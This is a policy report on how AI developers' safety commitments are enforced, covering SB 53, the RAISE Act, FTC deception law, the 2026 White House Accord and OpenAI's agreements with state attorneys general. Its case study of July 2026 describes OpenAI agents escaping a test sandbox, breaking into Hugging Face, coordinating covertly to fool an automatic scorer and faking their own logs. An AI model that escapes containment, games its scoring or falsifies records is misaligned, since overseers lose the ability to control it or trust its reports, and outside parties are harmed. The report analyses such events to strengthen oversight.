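# Investigating and sanctioning breaches of AI developers' safety commitments: how the institutions are designed

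## Safety commitments, breaches and the tasks of enforcement

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have promised to limit the models' dangers by testing each model before release, protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and monitoring what it does. Legislators in a few places have made some of these measures compulsory. A *safety commitment* is any such public promise or legal duty. A *breach* is conduct that falls short of what the commitment, read fairly, required at the time. Most companies with such commitments are *frontier developers*, a term that several US laws and bills use only for firms that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

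Enforcement runs from the first suspicion of a breach until nobody can challenge the penalty any longer. Several bodies usually share this work, and how they divide it strongly affects whether a developer has any reason to fear the outcome.

### Four kinds of commitment

A voluntary pledge is a promise that the law did not require the company to make. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

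A *safety framework* is a longer document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Under its own framework, called the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts models by level of risk. A model that reaches the "high" level for cybersecurity can trigger extra safeguards against deception or sabotage by the model itself.

The nearest example of a statutory duty is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the Act requires large developers to report to the state within 15 days when loss of control of a model leads to injury or damage, and within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

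Developers also make promises to officials to settle a dispute or clear a transaction. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI made concessions, which are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained a parallel set. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions across the two agreements. The one it regards as most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

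These kinds of commitment differ in legal force, and they overlap. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so the state can hold OpenAI to a standard that OpenAI's own staff wrote.

That overlap mattered within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only where high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI conceded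 that its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the documents ambiguous.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what a sentence meant and whether the model had a property that nobody can yet measure directly, and less about what OpenAI had done. Disputes like this are why the definition of a breach needs the phrases "read fairly" and "at the time". OpenAI pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model, while The Midas Project thought a company with unclear rules should clarify them before the release. If a developer may decide what its promise means on the day it ships the product, it can avoid almost any breach. But it would be equally unfair to hold a company to a precaution that nobody had thought of when it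 made the promise.

### Five tasks

Whatever the commitment, somebody has to do five things before a breach has a consequence that lasts.

| Task | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Picking up a sign that a developer may have broken a commitment | The developer's security staff, employees who speak out, victims, watchdog groups, journalists |
| Investigating | Gathering and testing evidence to establish what happened | The developer, outside researchers or auditors, an investigation board, a regulator, a prosecutor |
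| Making a finding | Concluding formally that a breach did or did not occur | A regulator, a tribunal, a court |
| Choosing a sanction | Imposing a fine, an order or a restriction on a model | A regulator or a court; within the company, its board |
| Reviewing the decision | Checking the finding and the sanction, with power to overturn them | A higher court, an appeal tribunal, or a trial court that hears the facts afresh |

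The two tasks people most often confuse are investigating and making a finding. An investigator can establish that a company ran no monitor on a particular test, but somebody must also decide that the company had committed to running one before anyone can call that a breach. The tasks also differ in the powers they require. Anyone can notice a possible breach, but an investigator without *compulsory powers* (legal powers to demand documents, testimony or access, with a penalty for refusing) sees only what the company agrees to show.

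### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a model set up to act through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the intrusion. The company was running an internal test of the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do.

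OpenAI gave its fullest account in a technical report published on 26 August. The agents got around the isolation and reached the internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the platform's production systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

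Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from outside OpenAI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been stuck on tasks with no solution. OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the models broke in to obtain the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

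Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion first and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had told law enforcement agencies but did not know whose model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. No alert went off at OpenAI until 19 July, and it concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found that credentials the agents had stored matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have missed that Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on its own systems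 days earlier.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

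California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that before the incident the company had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. On 21 July, OpenAI still described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". Five weeks later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not run its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests, although they covered much of its other internal work. It estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the attorney general has reported the earlier assurances accurately, they are hard to reconcile with the absence of these monitors.

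### Admitted facts, disputed breaches

OpenAI has since openly acknowledged that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. When a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued over the hack, an OpenAI spokesperson called the hack "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

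A company's promise to test dangerous models in isolation could be read as a promise of a result or as a promise to take reasonable care. On the first reading, the escape is itself the breach, and the admitted facts settle the matter. On the second, OpenAI has a defence, because it had tested the sandbox and the agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about, but the warnings in May and June and the missing monitors weaken that defence. Somebody with authority to interpret the promise has to choose between the two readings, because technical detail cannot settle which is right.

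Wijk and colleagues had no such authority, and their terms kept them from examining whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the tests in June, on which a finding of breach would probably depend. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they were to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The company could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. The researchers took no fee, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but they say that while drafting and negotiating redactions they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.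 Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little evidence about whether the managers should have intervened.

There may also be nobody entitled to punish a proven breach. After the incident, OpenAI said that its responders are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider with the logs could check to the minute whether they did so. But the statement does not name anyone who may impose a penalty if the responders let the run continue, and lawyers would have to judge whether a more general law provides for one. SB 53 seems to leave a similar gap. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the act so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, which suggests that the company did not think the act already required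 this.

Sometimes a body has a sanction that doesn't fit the breach. Under the agreement with Delaware, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can stop the release of a product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. That power would have made no difference in July, because the model that did most of the damage was never going to be a product.

Noticing a breach, the first task, is also less reliable than the July incident suggests. Hugging Face saw the attack because it was the target, and it could not tell where the attack came from. Noticing other breaches depends largely on what the developer chooses to reveal. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made 27 of them public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an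 ninh mạng*, citing NBC News. The incidents are the company's own reports, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Whether leaving the others unpublished broke the September pledge on disclosure depends on which incidents the pledge covered and how quickly OpenAI had promised to publish them. Victims won't necessarily press a case either. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

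The tasks do not always come in order, either. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI by early August to demand that it preserve its evidence, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. They also told it to protect employees who report misconduct and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A halt to testing is a heavy consequence, and they asked for it before anyone had made a finding. OpenAI had by then chosen to shut down the research model, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Voluntary measures like these can cost a company as much as a fine, but the company decides when they end.

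### The design question

Combining several of the five tasks in one body saves time and preserves knowledge that people lose when a case passes from one body to another. People who have read a thousand agent transcripts, for instance, are well placed to judge whether the company's conduct fell short. But there are also reasons for *separation of functions*, which means keeping those who investigate or prosecute a case apart from those who decide it. Investigators who have spent a year building a case are poor judges of its merits. A company may also tell less to investigators who can fine it. For example, OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts, knowing that the researchers could not impose sanctions.

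Another question is who should be able to stop an enforcement body. A court that can overturn a penalty protects a developer against a bad decision. Other ways of stopping a case are less welcome. Under *capture*, companies steer the body towards their own interests. Under *political control*, elected officials start, drop or redirect individual cases, for instance by dismissing the person in charge. Either can end a case before a judge sees it. Enforcement is *credible* when a developer expects it to happen and expects to lose more from it than it gains from the breach. A developer with contacts who can get its case dropped has little reason to expect either.

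## When a safety promise can be enforced

A company can break a public promise without breaking the law. Contract law mainly protects people who gave something in return for a promise, and nobody gives a developer anything for publishing a safety framework. An enforcer therefore needs some other rule that attaches legal consequences to the company's statements.

A safety promise can become enforceable in four ways. A consumer protection agency can treat a false public statement as deception. A legislature can require a developer to follow the framework it wrote. A regulator can accept a voluntary code as a way of complying with a legal duty, so a company that chooses the code has to follow it. Or a company can put its promise into a binding agreement with an attorney general, a state's chief legal officer.

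### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

None of these rules backed the best-known early promises. President Biden's White House negotiated eight voluntary commitments with leading AI companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangers, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

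*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

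Public disclosure is not the same as compliance, though. A company may guard its weights well but publish nothing, partly because a detailed account would help thieves, or it may publish an admirable policy that its engineers ignore. Some of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, and several signatories may never have built one. The zeros therefore mean that an outsider could not tell whether the 11 companies protected their weights, and neither could an enforcer without compulsory powers.

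In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. An enforcer could check such promises against what a company later did, but the companies had still not given anyone the power to act on the findings.

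### Deception and the White House Accord

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, explains that a company deceives when its words, silence or conduct mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that consumer worse off. To win a case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to establish three things:

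- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- A consumer acting reasonably would have taken it in the misleading sense.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A broken promise can also count as deception. For decades the FTC has brought deception cases against companies that published a privacy policy and then handled people's data differently.

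The most prominent safety promise of 2026 is a natural test for this theory. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Accord has four layers of controls:

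1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and the monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they reveal.

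The Accord makes nobody responsible for enforcing these controls. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says the 308-word document contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

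Whether the Accord meets the FTC's first element depends partly on its wording. AI Central objects that the Accord uses "should" throughout, which would make it closer to advice than to a promise. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories' declaration that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not any law requires it. That declaration is a statement about the companies themselves that could be false.

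Proving that it misled a reasonable consumer would be harder. Because there is no deadline, a company without an external auditor can reply that it is still looking for one. "Robust" and "independent" can mean many things. The easiest promise to test is that models will not hack other systems. If it guarantees a result, the next escape would break it. But Mascellino notes that by the time of the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. A reader who knew that would probably have understood the sentence as a promise to try hard.

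Materiality looks easier to establish, because a company that invites people to rely on a promise can hardly argue later that the promise was irrelevant to them. The Accord presents safe development as a way to build trust with customers and the public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended, according to The Western Journal.

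Opinions differ on whether the FTC would fill the gap. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism in the Accord, but reported that the FTC was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and that Trump and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had both promised strict enforcement of existing law. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. In July 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly skew their models' answers. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, considers the statement's theory of deception fairly aggressive.

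Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" in an interview reported by ABC News (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She also advised taking news of the investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chairman had said that only the president decides what it does.

Khan doubts the agency's will to act, but even a more independent FTC would face the separate problem of the Accord's vagueness. The law probably covers a clear lie, such as a signatory's claim that an outside auditor had checked controls that no auditor had seen. It is much less likely to cover a company that hired an auditor but gave it too little to examine. If the FTC did not try this argument, state attorneys general could, since every state has a consumer protection law.

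### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

Deception law punishes companies only for what they choose to say, and California's legislature wanted more than that. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

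*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company, such as a model getting around its overseers. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

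The act lets the developer decide what its framework promises. The framework could commit to outside testing of every model or only "where appropriate", and either would count as describing an approach to the topic. Once the framework is in place, the developer has to follow it. Failing to do so is itself a violation, and nobody has to show that a consumer read the framework.

SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer from making one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This rule too does not require a deceived consumer, so a false claim about the Accord's controls might be easier to pursue in California than under section 5, provided it concerned catastrophic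 risk.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, only the attorney general may sue, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The cap is unchanged in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish some information and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no fine if it does not. The section also does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that ignores one safeguard for six months may have committed one violation or many.

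New York amended its law to bring it close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation will cost it at most $1 million, where the original act allowed $10 million, and any later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

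| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must follow a framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who may sue over a breach | Only the attorney general | The attorney general; the act creates no right for private parties to sue |
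| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system day to day. After notice and a hearing, it may fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership statement or to correct false information, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This power is small, and the office's authority to write regulations could matter more, because the office can use it to add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation.

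Both laws depend heavily on the definition of catastrophic risk. In California it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An unsupervised cyberattack qualifies, but the Hugging Face intrusion did far less harm than that. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the intrusion fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. The duty to follow a framework might still have applied, since frameworks must cover internal use, but the missing monitors would have breached that duty only if OpenAI's framework had promised monitors on that kind of test.

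The other weakness is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the act binds companies to their commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they comply. Enforcement would have to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's suspicions.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since moved towards the critics' position. In an executive order of 18 September 2026, he gave experts two months to recommend improvements, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The ideas on their list included verifying frameworks against standards that an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by government, considers adequate. Another was to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to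 cover losses of control like the one in July. The two AI auditor laws Newsom had signed nine days earlier do not require developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

### Voluntary codes that count as compliance

A legislature can also give force to standards that others wrote. The European Union does this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

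SB 53 contains a smaller version that covers only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law, even if the federal government published it only as guidance.

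The developer gets a single set of rules to follow, but it can no longer treat guidance as optional. If it withdraws its declaration, California's own reporting rules apply again. The arrangement depends on those rules being mandatory, because a company that leaves a voluntary code with no legal duty behind it loses only some goodwill.

The Accord could hardly gain legal force this way. SB 53 accepts federal equivalents only for incident reporting, and none of the Accord's four layers contains a duty to report incidents to a government, so it would fall short even if it counted as a federal guidance document. Congress could instead write the Accord's steps into law. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Crowell & Moring see many of the same principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

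### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

California and Delaware could obtain concessions from OpenAI in 2025 because attorneys general supervise charities, and a charity controlled the company.

The safety terms mostly specify who decides and what they may consider. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

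These terms avoid some of the weaknesses of a framework. The committee can act below a threshold, so it does not have to establish what the threshold means. OpenAI offered the terms to get a transaction cleared, so it cannot easily describe them as aspirations. A developer can also revise its own framework whenever it likes, whereas on ordinary principles one party to an agreement cannot rewrite it alone.

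But the committee is not required to use its power to stop a release. If it studies a dangerous model and lets it through, an attorney general would struggle to call that a breach, unless the committee had never really done its job. The rule about the directors' reasons does impose a duty, but it is hard to enforce. A director who approves a release because a competitor is about to launch can always explain the vote in terms of the mission. To prove otherwise, an investigator would need board papers, private messages and testimony. The likely remedy would be a court order holding OpenAI to the terms, and only the two attorneys general are well placed to seek it.

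### Hard cases

Vague wording is a problem under all of these rules. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but when a statute imposes a penalty, they tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Either approach could apply to a developer's framework under SB 53, because the developer writes the framework and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. The act has no rule for choosing between them.

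However, a court can look beyond a commitment's wording to how the company applied it when nothing was in dispute. OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning across much of its internal work, which is some evidence of what it took "close oversight" to mean. If a developer had tested five earlier models in a certain way under the same wording and dropped the test for the sixth, the earlier practice would count against it.

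A safety promise is harder to enforce when the developer loosens it before doing something that would have broken it. Days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change. If it had kept the old wording and ignored it, people could have accused it of a breach. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has itself allowed the company to relax requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

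SB 53 permits changes of this kind. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no approval and need not wait to make the change. Suppose it drops a safeguard on the first of the month, releases a model without it on the second and publishes the new framework on the thirtieth. The attorney general could argue that the old framework remained binding until the developer published the new one, since a secret standard would defeat the purpose of publication. The developer would answer that the act plainly allows a month. The text does not settle the point, but a legislature could add one line making changes take effect only on publication.

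Even an open and lawful change to a safety promise can expose the developer to liability. The justification for the change is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so a false one could violate the ban on misleading statements. A company that leaves up an advertisement for the old safeguard might also face a deception claim.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involves problems of both wording and timing. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over whether a "high" cybersecurity rating required extra safeguards on its own or only together with long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said its tests had found no such autonomy and its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt any plan it likes, as long as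 it follows the plan and is honest about it.

If a court agreed with The Midas Project's reading of the sentence, OpenAI could argue that it had honestly read it differently. SB 53 makes a good-faith exception for statements, so OpenAI's public claim to have complied might be lawful if it was reasonable at the time. The penalty for failing to follow the framework has no such exception, so an honest misreading could still be a violation, though the court could treat it as a mild one when setting the fine.

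If OpenAI's clarification in the safety report released with the model only explained what the framework had always meant, the original wording still governs and a court has to interpret it. If the clarification changed the requirement, OpenAI had materially modified its framework and owed the public a revised version with a justification. The first reading is the better argument for OpenAI, but the company had conceded that the wording was ambiguous, which makes it harder to insist that the framework always had that meaning.

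If OpenAI's reading was right, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had only tested indirectly. An attorney general would have to show that those tests were unreasonable or that their results pointed to long-range autonomy. A framework that ties a safeguard to something nobody can measure puts that burden on the enforcer. The burden would shift to the developer if the framework required the safeguard unless the developer could show that the model lacked the ability.

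### Would companies simply promise less?

If a company can be fined over each specific sentence in its safety framework, a prudent lawyer will advise it to write fewer of them. Deception law has this effect most strongly, because a company that says nothing about safety has no statements to defend. A developer that publishes a detailed plan for protecting its model weights takes on a legal risk that a secretive competitor avoids. This discourages disclosure, so the public learns less.

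Fear of enforcement is at best a partial explanation for the Accord's weakness, because nobody was threatening to enforce it. In September 2026, AI Central observed, some of the companies that signed it had been calling for binding federal oversight, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted outside evaluators embedded in laboratories. The Accord they agreed to was far weaker, but they were negotiating with a president who had rejected new rules, which may also explain its terms.

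SB 53 only partly removes the option of promising less, which a legal minimum is usually said to do. A large developer must publish its approach to all ten topics and give public reasons if it retreats from a commitment, but it can still choose commitments so cautious that they would be difficult to break. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the act, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. It defends the general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to set good practice in advance and that the companies hold much of the expertise.

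That is a reasonable argument against writing every test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a few precautions that companies already accept. New York's legislature went further than California on substance in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable risk" is vague too, but a company could not have weakened that standard by editing its own framework. Wiley Rein's list of the amended act's requirements does not include this prohibition.

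The monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to adopt in August 2026 is an example of a narrower minimum. According to Constantin, it would cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI had an interest in this wording, which leaves out many other kinds of misbehaviour. But such a duty would apply to every developer the act covers, including those that had not promised any monitoring, and a company could not escape it by publishing a vaguer framework.

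## Powers to find the facts

Even if a duty to monitor models were precise, an enforcer would still have to find out whether a developer had complied. Nearly all the evidence is on the developer's computers or in the memories of its staff. An investigator needs six things to get it, and each does something the others cannot.

| What the investigator needs | What it offers | What it could settle about July 2026 |
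|---|---|---|
| Early notice | A chance to secure evidence before anyone deletes or changes it | How the test environment stood before OpenAI repaired it |
| Preserved logs | A record of what the model did and when each alarm went off | How long responders took to act on each warning |
| Internal documents | What people knew and wrote before they had a reason to defend it | Whether news of the agents' message board reached managers |
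| Sworn testimony | The reasons for decisions that nobody wrote down | Why on-call staff thought the test could continue in June |
| Access to the model and its test environment | What would have happened under other conditions | Whether OpenAI's current monitors would really have caught the agents a day before the break-in |
| Skilled staff | An understanding of what the rest means | Whether an odd passage in an agent's reasoning shows deception or confusion |

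Logs can be falsified, even though they look like the most objective of these. Some of the July agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An investigator would want copies that the agents could not alter, or the victim's records for comparison. Logs also take up a lot of space, so companies have an ordinary reason to delete them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, but it does not require developers to keep logs.

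The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues began with a letter dated 3 August asking OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including anything about when it became aware of the intrusion. They had not yet issued an order. The letter's force came mostly from its warning that OpenAI could face spoliation sanctions, which are penalties for losing or destroying evidence, if the matter reached court.

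### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but urgent ones go to whichever authority suits the case, which may be the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

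California's act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

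A thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the elements of that rule in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might just have used every means available to solve their tasks. OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited.

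The case for deception has since become stronger, because the logs were faked and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI published its technical report 16 days after the hearing, so unless the company had briefed the office privately, Snow could not have known the details of the incident he was judging.

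Arnold and Llerena object to requiring a report only if a model deceived its developer, because officials need the report to learn whether it did. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even if they cause no harm.

The timing of the July incident supports requiring reports of events that injure nobody. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report under the 15-day rule would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. A report on what an OpenAI team saw in late May, when agents were already reaching the internet without permission, would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the attack, but the act did not require one because nobody had been injured.

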